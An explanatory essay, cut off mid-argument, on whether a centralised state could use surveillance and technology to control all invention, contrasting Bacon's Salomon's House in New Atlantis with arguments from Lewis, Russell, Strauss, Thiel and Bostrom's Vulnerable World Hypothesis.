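# Could a centralised state use technology to control all other technology? The argument and its contrast with Bacon's project

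## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some inventions could do so much harm that a government might want nobody to build them. To enforce such a ban, the government has to find out what people are making in laboratories, workshops and homes, and stop them before they finish. If the dangerous invention is large and slow to build, inspectors and police may be enough. If it is small or easy to hide, the government needs better instruments than the people it is watching have, and in the extreme case it may need the most powerful technology of all. It would also have to keep improving that technology, because the people it restrains go on learning, so a state that set out to hold back invention could end up inventing more than anyone else in the country.

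The idea of a state using technology to control all other technology is not contradictory as long as the state exempts itself. The open question is whether one central authority could do this, and what would follow for everyone else if it did.

Francis Bacon (1561–1626), an English statesman and philosopher, comes into the argument because he is the best-known advocate of enlarging human power through organised invention. He proposed a programme of experimental science that he hoped would give humanity power over nature and relieve suffering. Some later readers have suspected that it leads to rule over people. The literary scholar C. S. Lewis, in *The Abolition of Man*, lectures from 1943, called Bacon the "chief trumpeter of the new era" and thought he shared the magician's goal of bending reality to human wishes. The investor Peter Thiel and his co-author Sam Wolfe, in *Voyages to the End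 of the World* (First Things, 2025), read Bacon's story *New Atlantis* as the blueprint for a world empire. But Bacon's project was directed at problems like disease and scarcity, while a government that wants to stop an inventor faces a person who, unlike a disease, can read the rules, look for gaps in them and move abroad.

Two public arguments have made the question topical in 2025 and 2026. Since September 2025, Peter Thiel, co-founder of PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has warned in lectures and essays that efforts to restrain technology lead towards a single world government (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*). Meanwhile, governments and companies have looked for ways to limit or slow artificial intelligence (AI). The European Union has passed an AI Act, and in September 2026 the heads of some of the largest AI companies publicly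 supported a slower pace (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

### Power over nature and power over people

Power over nature is the ability to make the physical world do what someone wants. For example, a heated greenhouse lets a gardener grow tomatoes in March. Power over people is the ability to make others do things or keep them from doing them. A landlord who can change the locks has this kind of power over a tenant.

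The philosopher Bertrand Russell (1938), in *Power*, made the same distinction, and he thought the growing power over matter that science gave people was the chief cause of change in the modern world. He divided power over people by how others exercise it: by imprisoning or killing them, by offering or withholding rewards such as jobs, or by influencing their opinions through propaganda in the widest sense. He included military drill in the last group, although a drilled soldier acts from habit and needs no opinion.

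A government that wanted to stop an engineer could arrest her, refuse her a licence, or have future engineers brought up to think the work is shameful. It has to find her before it can arrest her, but upbringing also influences people the government has never identified, so where it works it needs much less surveillance. Upbringing is also the more disturbing method, for reasons that Lewis went on to develop.

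In the chapter *The Forms of Power*, Russell defines power as "the production of intended effects". He saw that this makes power a matter of degree but leaves many comparisons undecided. Suppose two artists both want to paint good pictures and to become rich. One paints well and stays poor, and the other gets rich on bad pictures. There is no way to say which of them has more power. A state and its inventors can be hard to compare for much the same reason. The state might be much worse than they are at making things and still be able to stop them, or much better and unable to. The test is therefore whether the state can produce the particular effect it intends, which is that nobody builds what it forbids, and not whether it has the better technology.

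Lewis denied that power over nature can be separated from power over people. His examples were the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive. In peacetime anyone with the money can use them, but paying to use them does not make a person stronger, because others can refuse to sell, forbid the sale or shut the factory. The same person is also a target for bombs from the aeroplane and propaganda over the wireless. With contraception, the living decide whether future generations exist and, if governments take up selective breeding, what characteristics they have. Lewis concluded that what people call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people hold over others, using nature as the tool.

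He was describing a problem that better morals would not cure. He conceded that public ownership of factories and public control of research would make a difference, but only by moving the power elsewhere. Without a world state, one nation would hold power over others. Within a world state or a nation, the government would in practice hold power over the people.

This argument works well for aeroplanes, and for anything else that people must keep buying or that somebody else operates for them. It works less well where the power consists of knowledge that nobody can take back. A midwife who knows that clean hands prevent infection has a real power over disease, and no supplier can cut her off from it. How far a state could control a given technology depends a good deal on whether people rely more on suppliers and operators to use it or more on their own knowledge.

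### Control technology and the people who hold it

Control technology is technology used to detect, limit or direct what other people do with technology. An everyday example is the feature in many photocopiers that blocks the copying of banknotes. A speed camera is another example, and it combines Lewis's two kinds of power by using optics and electronics to change how people drive.

Companies also own such devices. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Julie Cohen (2025) describes two worries about digital technology. Some critics focus on how it adds to state power by making it easier to watch, track, sort, censor and imprison people. Others focus on the giant platform companies, whose control over the conditions of economic, social and political life has become a problem that lawmakers cannot easily solve. A company that runs an app store, for example, can keep a program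 off millions of phones without any legislature voting on it.

A centralised state is one in which a single authority makes the main decisions and can enforce them without the consent of other bodies. If a ministry in the capital can close a village school over the local council's objections, the state is centralised in that respect. A centralised state need not be competent or cruel. It may be unable to collect its own taxes, let alone monitor every workshop.

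A world state is a single government with effective power over the whole world and no outside rival. Today a firm that cannot get a licence in one country can try another. Under a world state it could not, because there would be, in Thiel's phrase from the Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024), "no outside left". No world state has ever existed. The United Nations comes closest, but it mostly advises governments that keep their own armies.

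Power is concentrated when a very small group can decide matters for everyone and nobody can remove or resist it. This would happen in a tennis club if the treasurer held the only keys, the bank password and the list of members entitled to vote. The other members could still call a meeting, but it would not change anything. Lewis expected the conquest of nature to end in something like this, with "a few hundreds of men" ruling billions.

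A state can be centralised without reaching that point. Its decisions may all come from one capital even though voters can dismiss the government and courts can overrule it. Concentration of power also doesn't have to begin in a ministry, since a company or a faction of officers could in principle achieve it. The distinction matters because someone can favour a strong central regulator for a dangerous technology and still object to any arrangement that makes the regulator impossible to remove.

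Dispersed innovators are the many independent inventors, firms and researchers who can develop technology without permission from one authority. They include a student who assembles a drone from mail-order parts, and a company with ten thousand employees if it needs nobody's permission to start a project. A state that wanted to control all technology would have to watch these innovators, and some writers hope that they would also prevent it from succeeding.

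### Possible, lasting, good

Arguments about technological control tend to mix up three questions that need separate answers: whether such control is technically possible, whether a state could keep it for long, and whether it would be good.

Whether control is technically possible depends partly on what inspectors could see and on how much harm a single failure could do. A car factory is harder to hide than a home brewery, so a ban on cars would be far easier to police than a ban on beer. A tax office that catches 95 out of 100 evaders is doing very well, but a government that catches 95 out of 100 groups building a weapon able to kill millions has still missed five. Controlling one conspicuous technology is therefore a much more modest aim than controlling all technology, and evidence that a state could do the first does not show that it could do the second.

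Whether control would last depends on politics as much as machinery. In Conversations with Tyler's *Harvey Mansfield on Machiavelli, Straussianism, and the Character of Liberal Democracy* (2026), the political theorist Harvey Mansfield argued that nobody can stop or reverse technology, because each country has to defend itself against the others. Once one country has gunpowder, the rest must have it. If Mansfield is right, no state with rivals can safely give up military invention for good. Its government could still forbid private research and run its own weapons laboratories, but it would risk falling behind countries that draw on everyone's ideas.

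A world state would escape Mansfield's argument because it would have no rivals to fear, but its own rulers could still destabilise it. In *The Forms of Power*, Russell pointed out that founding a dictatorship takes quite different qualities from inheriting one. He argued that successors rise through intrigue and court favour and are generally less impressive than the founder, so instability, palace revolutions and an eventual return to some other system become likely. Writing in 1938, he added that modern methods might offset this tendency, though nobody could yet tell how far. His argument applies best to personal rule, since a party or bureaucracy with a settled way of choosing its leaders is less exposed to this problem.

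Lewis gave a reason to think that control could eventually become permanent. Ordinarily, each generation shapes the next, which rebels and undoes some of the work. But if one age could use selective breeding and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it pleased, they would never rebel. Lewis imagined that power and did not show that anyone could acquire it. But he did recognise that, for control to be permanent, rulers would have to be able to shape what later people want as well as what they can do.

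Philosophers who write about world government separate the issues in a similar way. *World government* (Lu, 2006) defines the term as the union of all humankind under one common political authority, and notes disputes over whether a world state is inevitable, whether it would be stable, and whether people should desire or fear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* groups critics' objections under feasibility, desirability and necessity.

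Necessity is the idea most likely to cause confusion, because people who become convinced that the world needs something can easily assume that the world can have it. Around 1960 the American thinkers Reinhold Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau concluded that nuclear weapons had made a world state logically necessary, even though both were realists, who explain international politics by the rivalry of states. But as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts, the Cold War had by then made true global government plainly impossible.

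People disagree sharply about whether a world state would be good. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* defends people's ability to leave a country. People who can move abroad can "vote with their feet", so governments have to compete for them. A world state would end that choice and that competition, and at worst it could become a tyranny that no one could leave. The essay adds that the world's major problems probably do not require a world state. Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, in *The controversial case for a world government*, replies that a single government need not bring tyranny, and that it may be more plausible and more desirable than most people suppose.

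Much of this disagreement depends on what each side compares a world state with. Someone who thinks ordinary cooperation between countries can handle dangerous inventions has little reason to accept even a small risk of permanent tyranny. But someone who thinks one uncontrolled invention could kill most of humanity has to weigh two irreversible outcomes and ask how long the tyranny would last. A bad regime that collapses after thirty years is a catastrophe for the people who live under it, but unlike extinction, it leaves later generations who can recover.

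## Who controls inventions in Bacon's project

In *Novum Organum* (1620), the book that sets out his scientific method, Bacon complained that people invented too little rather than too much, and he blamed the institutions of his day. Universities kept scholars to the writings of a few authors and treated anyone who disagreed as a troublemaker. Researchers could not reward good work themselves, because money and honours came from the public and from powerful people who mostly knew little about science. Worst of all, in Bacon's view, sensible people had decided that great discoveries were impossible and had stopped looking for them.

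Bacon did notice that governments have reasons to fear novelty. People distrust a change in the state even when it is an improvement, he wrote, because government rests on authority and opinion, and change unsettles what is established. He thought the sciences and practical arts were different, and wanted them to be like mines, with the noise of new work on every side. On this view a ruler can keep the laws fixed and leave the laboratories alone, which works only if nothing the laboratories produce unsettles the state.

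### Three grades of ambition

In aphorism 129 of the first book of *Novum Organum*, Bacon ranked three kinds of ambition. The lowest, which he called vulgar, is the desire to extend one's own power in one's own country. The second is the desire to extend one's country's power over other nations, which he thought more dignified but just as greedy. The noblest is the desire to extend the power of the human race over the universe. He wrote that this power depends wholly on the arts and sciences, because "we cannot command nature except by obeying her". For example, someone who wants to make ice in July has to find out what makes water freeze.

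By this ranking, much of what states do with technology looks bad. A ruler who watches the printers to stay in office has the lowest ambition, and one who hoards weapon designs to dominate a neighbour has the middle one. But Bacon left no place for a government that restrains inventors to protect humankind, and so exercises power over people while claiming the noblest motive. Such protection is the reason people consider controlling technology in the first place.

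Bacon may have seen no need for the category. He wrote that discoveries bring benefits "without causing harm or sorrow to any". Yet a few paragraphs later he named gunpowder, along with printing and the magnetic compass, as one of three inventions that had changed the whole world, and he must have known that gunpowder had caused sorrow. At the end of the aphorism, he argued that misuse is no argument against the arts, since people also misuse wit, courage, strength and wealth. Once humankind recovers its right over nature, he wrote, "the exercise thereof will be governed by sound reason and true religion". He gave no argument for that prediction, and much of the later criticism of his project comes from people who do not believe it.

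### Inside Salomon's House

Bacon imagined an institution to carry out his project in *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story that his chaplain William Rawley published in 1627, the year after Bacon died. European sailors lost in the Pacific reach Bensalem, an island kingdom whose people know all about Europe, although nobody in Europe has heard of it. Its research college is Salomon's House. One of the college's senior members, known as a Father, privately tells the narrator that its purpose is to gain "the knowledge of Causes, and secret motions of things" and to enlarge "Human Empire" until people can do everything that is possible.

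"Empire" in that phrase means power over things. The Father lists rooms whose air cures diseases, water that prolongs life, fruit trees that bear early and engines that raise winds. He also describes guns more violent than any in Europe and a fire that burns in water. In a preface reprinted in *The works of Francis Bacon, lord chancellor of England*, Rawley described the college as a model for producing great works "for the benefit of men". He thought the model too vast to imitate in every respect but believed most of what it contained was within human power.

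A king called Solamona founded the college about 1,900 years before the sailors arrived. He thought his country so fortunate that almost any change would make it worse, so he restricted the entry of foreigners and forbade his subjects to sail outside the crown's territories. Foreigners who landed were free to leave, but the state supported those who stayed, and in all that time only thirteen had chosen to go home.

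Solamona exempted only the college's members from the travel ban. Every twelve years two ships set out with three fellows on each. The ships return, and the fellows stay abroad until the next mission, posing as people of other nations. They carry treasure to buy books, instruments and samples, and to reward people who help them. The official who explains this to the sailors calls it a trade in light, meaning knowledge, but the island pays with treasure and sends no knowledge back. He refuses to tell them where the ships go or how the ordinary seamen avoid discovery.

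The college employs twelve of these foreign agents, called Merchants of Light, and twenty-four other fellows who work in groups of three. Some collect experiments from books, some collect them from crafts and from practices that nobody has yet made into an art, and some try new experiments of their own. Compilers arrange these experiments in tables, and the Benefactors search them for practical uses. The whole college then meets to discuss the results. After these meetings, three fellows called Lamps design deeper experiments, the Inoculators carry them out, and the Interpreters of Nature turn the findings into general principles.

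The college assigns jobs according to the method of *Novum Organum*, in which researchers work up from experiments to general principles and then back down to new works. Bacon also said there that his method left little to individual brilliance, because it followed fixed rules. An organisation can therefore divide the work among people of ordinary ability. This also means that no single fellow is likely to understand a discovery well enough to take it elsewhere, so the results stay with the college.

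When the fellows make a discovery, they consult about whether to publish it. All of them swear to conceal whatever they decide to keep secret. The Father says of these secrets, "some of those we do reveal sometimes to the State, and some not". An invention in Bensalem can therefore be announced to the public, revealed to the government in confidence, or kept within the college. Fathers make the public announcements on tours of the main cities, where they present useful inventions and warn of coming plagues, storms and shortages.

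The Father gives no rule for choosing among these. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon*, a sympathetic commentary, says that the fellows weigh the consequences of each invention and withhold what might be harmful, if necessary even from the state. That is a reasonable guess, given the guns on the Father's list and the poisons that the fellows test on animals. But Bacon wrote only that they conceal what they "think fit to keep secret". They could as easily hide an invention because it would embarrass them or because having secrets makes their college more important.

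### Four points of contrast

A state that set out to control technology would differ from Salomon's House in what it controls, what it aims to achieve, who decides and who is denied information.

| | Salomon's House | A state that controls technology |
|---|---|---|
| What is under control | Nature: heat, winds, plants, animals, disease | Other people's inventions |
| Aim | To extend what people can do | To restrict what people do |
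| Who decides | The researchers | The government |
| Who stays in ignorance | Foreigners, the public and sometimes the government | Inventors, who do not know what the government can see |

The last row matters because a government that polices invention has to know what everyone is making. Bensalem's government does not even know what its own best researchers have made. A modern government may be in the same position if an AI company keeps a new system secret.

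The two also need very different means of control. The fellows control their inventions by keeping them secret, which thirty-six colleagues under oath can do without inspectors. But silence protects a secret only until someone else discovers it. If a blacksmith in Bensalem discovered the recipe for the fire that burns in water, the fellows could pay him and put up his statue, as they do for the author of every valuable invention, and ask him to take the oath. If he refused and kept selling it, they would have to give up the secret or stop him, and stopping him would require inspectors too. Bacon never describes such a case, so readers cannot know which the fellows would choose.

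He also never says that the college has a legal monopoly. When the Father mentions goods in use throughout the kingdom, he says that the college keeps patterns of them "if they did flow from our invention", which leaves room for inventions from elsewhere. Some of the fellows collect what craftsmen already know. But no rival body appears in the story, and the travel ban means that only the college can go abroad for books and machines. A craftsman on the island therefore competes with people who can study foreign work and have no duty to share what they learn with him.

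The aims are also closer than the table suggests. The fellows extend what can be done, but other islanders cannot use the discoveries they keep secret. They also work inside a state whose founder wanted it never to change. Bensalem combines the fixed government and constantly advancing science that Bacon kept apart in *Novum Organum*. The consultations on publishing may make this possible, because they let the fellows withhold a discovery before it disturbs the laws. Bacon does not say this explicitly, but it is hard to see how else an island with submarines and some ability to fly could have kept the same constitution for 1,900 years.

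Bacon also did not expect researchers outside the story to decide everything for themselves, since he wanted the king's help. He dedicated both *The Advancement of Learning* (1605) and the *Great Instauration* (1620), the larger work to which *Novum Organum* belongs, to James I. In the dedication of the *Great Instauration* he asked James to imitate Solomon by having a natural history compiled. Writing in The New Atlantis, a journal named after Bacon's story, the historian Stephen McKnight connects the college's name with the court's habit of portraying James as a new Solomon. A king who pays for research can ask to see the results. The fellows in the story can withhold an invention from the state, but it is harder to imagine an English college withholding an improved cannon from James I.

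The college also has influence over people that does not come from its wind engines. When a Father visits the city, the first to do so in a dozen years, the officers of the city's companies walk behind him and the crowd stands in better order than any army. At the feast honouring the father of a large family, he dines alone unless one of his descendants belongs to Salomon's House, in which case that descendant may sit with him. The fellows also have authority to say which marvels are real miracles. Bensalem is Christian because one of them certified a pillar of light at sea as the work of God, yet the college has machines for projecting light and a house for producing illusions. It fines any fellow who presents a natural effect as something stranger than it is, but only other fellows are in a position to catch him.

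Bacon leaves unclear whether anyone could remove or resist the fellows of Salomon's House. Bensalem has a king, whose charter and golden seal appear at the family feast, and governors who enforce the law. But Bacon does not say who appoints the fellows, only that they have novices and apprentices, or what the king could do if he learned they had kept a secret from him. Rawley's preface to *New Atlantis* contains a simple explanation for the gap. Bacon had meant to add a set of laws for the best kind of commonwealth, but he saw that it would be a long job and went back to collecting natural history, which he much preferred.

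### Reform, warning or empire

Readers have filled that gap in incompatible ways. McKnight believes that Bacon's religion was sincere and that it unified the project. The sailors pray when they are lost and find land the next day. The islanders received the Bible in a floating chest, sent by one of Christ's apostles. McKnight thinks Bacon wanted to reform religion to repair humanity's relation to God, and to reform natural philosophy to recover the dominion over nature that God had given humanity. He disagrees with scholars, from Howard White in 1968 to Jerry Weinberger, who think that Bacon used religious language to hide a secular programme.

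If McKnight is right, Bacon expected religious reform to accompany scientific reform, which makes the sentence about "sound reason and true religion" easier to understand. But even if Bacon was entirely sincere about God, he could still have been wrong to trust thirty-six people under an oath with the power.

Louise Liebeskind, in *If Scientists Were Angels*, another essay in The New Atlantis, thinks readers are wrong to treat Bensalem as something Bacon hoped for or foresaw. He set the story in his own time and gave the islanders advantages that no real nation has. They live in peace, have no religious quarrels, scorn money, control their lust and do not pry into state secrets. Liebeskind concludes that a society like that may found an institution for doing everything possible, but any other society should hesitate. She also points out that the college's engines could have raised the storm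 that brought the sailors to the island, and that its lights could have made the miraculous pillar. She says Bacon gives readers endless grounds for suspicion but no hard evidence.

Her reading explains the oddly perfect islanders better than it explains the college. Rawley, who knew Bacon well, called the college a model and thought that people could build most of it. Bacon also shows little hesitation in *Novum Organum*, where he tries to recruit helpers and tells them that discoveries harm nobody. He may have grown more cautious in fiction, or he may have wanted the college without the circumstances that make it safe.

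Liebeskind reports that Robert Faulkner concluded that Salomon's House combines religious, political and scientific power in one opaque machine, and gives an obedient people only what it wants them to have. Weinberger called the islanders "contented cows". Neither conclusion requires a secret plot, because Bacon describes both the secrecy and the obedience.

Thiel and Wolfe, in their First Things essay, do find a plot. They think that Bacon was a closet atheist who hid a confession in the story. In their reading, the central figure is Joabin, a learned Jewish merchant who befriends the narrator. They identify him as the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian prophecy, rules the world before its end. They argue that the college divides its labour too finely for any fellow to direct it, so it must have a general secretary, and that only Joabin knows enough about the island's government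 to do the job. They also ask why the Father describes his weapons to visitors whose countries do not know that Bensalem exists. Since those countries cannot be planning to attack the island, they infer that he is announcing an attack by Bensalem. They believe the part of the story that Bacon left unwritten is the founding of a worldwide technocratic empire.

Thiel and Wolfe have some evidence for their view. The college does send spies abroad, and Bacon had national ambitions. They point out that he argued in Parliament for seizing Spanish territories, including Peru, where the sailors begin their voyage. Oddly, they quote the line about the consultations on publishing but leave out the clause about keeping inventions from the state. That clause is better evidence that the college stands above the government than anything they say about Joabin.

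Other details in *New Atlantis* count against them. Joabin does not behave like a hidden ruler. The city assigns him to help entertain the visiting Father, who commands him to carry a message to the sailors. The college does not obviously need a secretary, since its members review their work in meetings of "our whole number". As for invasion, the islanders remember a king who captured an entire enemy force and released it in return for an oath of peace. They believe that God destroyed Atlantis soon after it sent out fleets of conquest.

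The Father's decision to let the narrator publish what he has heard does need explaining. Liebeskind suggests that European ships were improving and would soon have found the island anyway, so its leaders chose to reveal themselves before a conflict began. This is a guess too, but it does not assume an invasion fleet, which Bacon never mentions.

In *Corrupting the Katechon*, the theologian Douglas Farrow (2026) calls Thiel and Wolfe's decoding of the story unreliable and the charge of atheism highly debatable. His best example is Joabin, whom Bacon describes as a circumcised Jew. Thiel and Wolfe add that the narrator learned of the circumcision in scandalous circumstances, and they conclude that Joabin is gay, which lets them match him to a verse in the Book of Daniel. Farrow thinks this is an embellishment and that it echoes Vladimir Solovyov's 1900 tale of the Antichrist, in which a circumcision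 matters to the plot.

Despite his tone, Farrow agrees with Thiel and Wolfe that Bacon planted coded warnings about Bensalem's "antichristic potential" and that fear of invention is no remedy. He says people need prudence, but asks whose prudence they should rely on. Thiel and Wolfe think the later danger lies in attempts to halt science, and they hope entrepreneurs can move too fast for a world government to capture them. Farrow replies that the same entrepreneurs are working on biometrics, surveillance and the control of data. His objection does not depend on any reading of Bacon, and it applies equally to the fellows of Salomon's House, who also ask everyone to trust their judgement about what to reveal.

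### The "torture" quotation

Thiel and Wolfe also quote Bacon as writing in *Novum Organum* that "nature unveils her secrets only under the torture of experimentation". The closest passage is aphorism 98. In James Spedding's standard translation, Bacon wrote that nature's secrets "reveal themselves more readily under the vexations of art" than when people leave nature alone. He was saying that one way of learning about nature works better than another, not that it is the only way. He compared this to people, whose character shows more clearly when they are in trouble.

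In *Francis Bacon and the 'vexations of art'*, Merchant (2012) traced how translators and scholars since the seventeenth century have rendered Bacon's Latin *vexationes* as torments or tortures. Antoine de la Salle's French version of 1800, for instance, describes nature as "tormented and as it were tortured" by art. Merchant grants that it may be impossible to be certain what Bacon meant, but she thinks the context favours a forceful meaning.

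Pesic, in *Wrestling With Proteus*, reads the word more gently. Bacon liked the myth of Proteus, a sea god who changes shape when seized and gives up his knowledge only to a person who holds on. Pesic thinks Bacon presents this as a heroic struggle that tests both sides, rather than the torture of a helpless victim. In *Proteus Rebound*, Pesic (2008) noted that Merchant had by then agreed that Bacon did not advocate torturing nature, although she still traced the experimental method to the torture of human beings. Thiel and Wolfe's sentence is therefore a loose paraphrase with respectable precedents, and they should not have put it in quotation marks as Bacon's.

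The dispute over Bacon's wording matters less to the control of inventions than its intensity suggests. A chemist who melts an ore forces nature in the strongest sense, but this gives the chemist no power over other people. The wording would matter much more if Bacon had meant to apply his method to people.

### From nature to people

Bacon meant to apply his method to people too, at least as a subject of study. In aphorism 127 of *Novum Organum* he said that it should cover ethics and politics as well as physics, and that he was forming tables of discovery for anger, fear and shame just as for heat and cold. If knowing the causes of heat gives people power over heat, then knowing the causes of fear might give somebody power over frightened people, though Bacon did not say who that would be.

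Lewis's argument in *The Abolition of Man* depends on this possibility. Its milder half, that people who can withhold a technology have power over those who use it, requires only that somebody can withhold it. In Bensalem the fellows can, because they take an oath of secrecy. The contrast between power over nature and power over people breaks down there because of that secrecy. If the fellows published everything, an islander who learned how to grow early fruit or purify water would no longer depend on them for it.

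Lewis thought human nature would be the last part of nature that people learned to control, and he called those who finally controlled it the Conditioners. Earlier teachers had also tried to shape the young, but they passed on a moral code that also bound the teachers themselves. Lewis called this code the Tao, meaning the basic moral norms that people receive rather than invent. The Conditioners would not be bound by it. They could produce any conscience they liked in other people and would have to decide which.

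C. S. Lewis argued that the few people who shape everyone else's values could not appeal to duty or the survival of the species to guide their choices, because they also decide whether anyone feels duty or cares about survival. Once they have explained away every reason, they can act only on impulse, and impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather. So the conquest of nature would end with everyone else ruled by a few people who are themselves ruled by natural impulses.

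To get this far Lewis needs three further assumptions:

- The technique has to work almost perfectly. He admitted that past planners of education had achieved very little, and he thanked the obstinacy of real mothers, nurses and children for it.
- One group has to control the technique, with an all-powerful state behind it. If two rival groups had it, each could raise people who would resist the other.
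- The rulers have to have given up the moral code themselves. Lewis said that if they still accepted a duty, they would remain subject to conscience and the final conquest would not have happened. To that extent his conclusion is true by definition.

Bacon would have rejected the assumption about the rulers' morals, since he expected reason and religion to govern the use of power. But the first two assumptions are enough to settle who controls whom. Even perfectly moral rulers would hold as much power as the Conditioners if they could design their subjects' wishes, so their subjects would be more fortunate but no freer.

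Lewis's argument about Bacon himself is weaker. In a passage that Liebeskind quotes, Lewis compares Bacon to Marlowe's Faustus, who wants "gold and guns and girls" and not truth. He says Bacon condemned people who value knowledge for its own sake, because they treat knowledge as a mistress when it ought to be a wife. Liebeskind gives Bacon's fuller comparison, in which knowledge should be neither a courtesan for pleasure nor a bondwoman who works for her master's gain. Lewis left out the bondwoman, and so omitted Bacon's objection to the greed that Lewis accuses him of.

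*Novum Organum* does not fit the charge very well either. In it, Bacon said that contemplating things as they are is worthier in itself than all the fruit of inventions, and that works are more valuable as pledges of truth than as comforts. *The New Atlantis of Francis Bacon* adds that Faustus made a private bargain for selfish ends, while Bacon called on all his countrymen to work together for the common good. Faustus belongs near the bottom of Bacon's own ranking. None of this refutes Lewis's general argument, which is about what happens to people without power and does not depend on Bacon's motives.

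The political philosopher Leo Strauss came to a similar fear through a different argument, in an exchange with the French philosopher Alexandre Kojève published in 1954. Kojève held that history was moving towards a "universal and homogeneous state", which would include all of humanity and have no classes. Everyone would recognise everyone else as an equal, so nobody would have a reason to fight or rebel.

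Strauss doubted that this would satisfy everybody, and he pointed out that somebody would still have to govern. Few citizens would be wise, and the wise would not want the job, so the state would have an unwise head, whom he called the Universal and Final Tyrant. To stay in power, this ruler would have to suppress any thinking that cast doubt on the state, especially philosophy. Philosophers had survived earlier tyrants by going abroad or hiding what they meant. A universal state would leave them nowhere to go, and the conquest of nature would give its ruler practically unlimited means of finding and crushing even modest attempts at independent thought.

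Strauss starts with a world state that already exists, because he is replying to someone who predicted one, and asks what an unwise ruler would do with modern science. The conquest of nature does not produce the tyrant in this argument, so Strauss needs a separate reason to expect such a state. Bacon's project does not supply one. Admirers of Bacon founded the Royal Society, which became known for a journal that any foreigner could read, and Europe's states went on fighting each other using each other's discoveries.

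Strauss claims less than Lewis about how long such a tyranny could last. Lewis's Conditioners make people who never want to rebel. Strauss's tyrant can search every house but cannot redesign people, and Strauss expected that some would always revolt against the universal state. He thought that even a revolt that only restarted history from the beginning would be better than letting the state continue.

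Strauss's argument also depends on who receives the inventions. Fellows like those of Salomon's House could frustrate the tyrant by keeping their best discoveries from him, or they could hand everything over and become his most useful servants. Even a tyrant who had every invention might not gain from all of them. His informers could use hidden microphones, but a good cipher would help the people they were after. Strauss assumed, without showing it, that science would help the searchers more than the people hiding from them.

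## Why a state that restrains technology needs technology

Strauss's tyrant searches houses to stay in power. A government with no such ambition might want to search them too, if people could build something terrible at home. Five steps lead from a reasonable ban to a very powerful state:

1. Some inventions would let a small group of people do enormous harm.
2. Knowledge of how to make them spreads, and nobody can recall it.
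3. A ban therefore has to reach everyone who is able to break it.
4. Reaching all of those people takes advanced monitoring and enforcement.
5. So the state that enforces the ban must hold technology that it denies to others.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out the reasoning behind these steps in detail in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), though he did not number them or say that anyone should build such a state.

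### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do some harm or bring mixed results. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back in the urn.

Bostrom's main example changes one fact about the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If the government had closed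 the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess what the danger was, and some would have guessed right. The government could have confiscated batteries and window panes, but broken glass would have remained in the countryside for years. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version, people destroy many cities.

Bostrom's "easy nukes" case is imaginary, so it cannot show that anyone will invent such a weapon. He treats that as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no possible technology would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is growing more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

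Some groups have had the motive. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The damage such a group could do depends on how much harm each weapon causes as well as how hard it is to make. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people who need a year to make one weapon. If it were a small, bulky nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but if it were a germ that could kill billions after a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. So an invention can be fairly hard to make and still satisfy the first step.

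Bostrom hypothesises that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and nothing reliably settles the most serious conflicts between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if they lost a great deal by doing so. By devastation he means, at a minimum, the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade.

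He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How the harm comes about | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states have reasons to use a devastating weapon | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
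| 2b | Very many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance and ordinary enforcement |
| 0 | Nobody intends harm, but the technology has a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before the first use |

The five steps deal with type 1. Watching workshops would not stop a president who expects to win by striking first, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their own people. Type 0 is a problem for anyone who hopes to make invention safe by moving it into government laboratories. In 1954 American government scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. The fallout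 poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### Who the ban has to reach

Dangerous knowledge almost always spreads once many people share it. If 100 physicists each have a 2% chance of publishing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Other researchers may also discover the secret independently. Bostrom's examples of attempts to suppress knowledge are mostly failures. American agencies failed to block the publication of strong encryption in the 1970s and 1980s, and a dispute over whether to publish some bird flu research drew more attention to the research. He adds that this record may mislead, because a successfully suppressed secret would not appear in it.

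But a person who knows how to build something may still be unable to build it. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets of the hydrogen bomb, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. As far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had any nuclear weapon. When knowledge spreads, a ban has to reach large numbers of people only if the materials are about as easy to get as the knowledge.

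Most laws also work without reaching everyone who could break them. Nearly everybody could rob a shop, but most never consider it, and the prospect of prison deters many of the rest. Bostrom worries about people whom no punishment would deter, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would be over 60 people in a country of 60 million. If each of them could destroy a city, the state would have to stop them beforehand.

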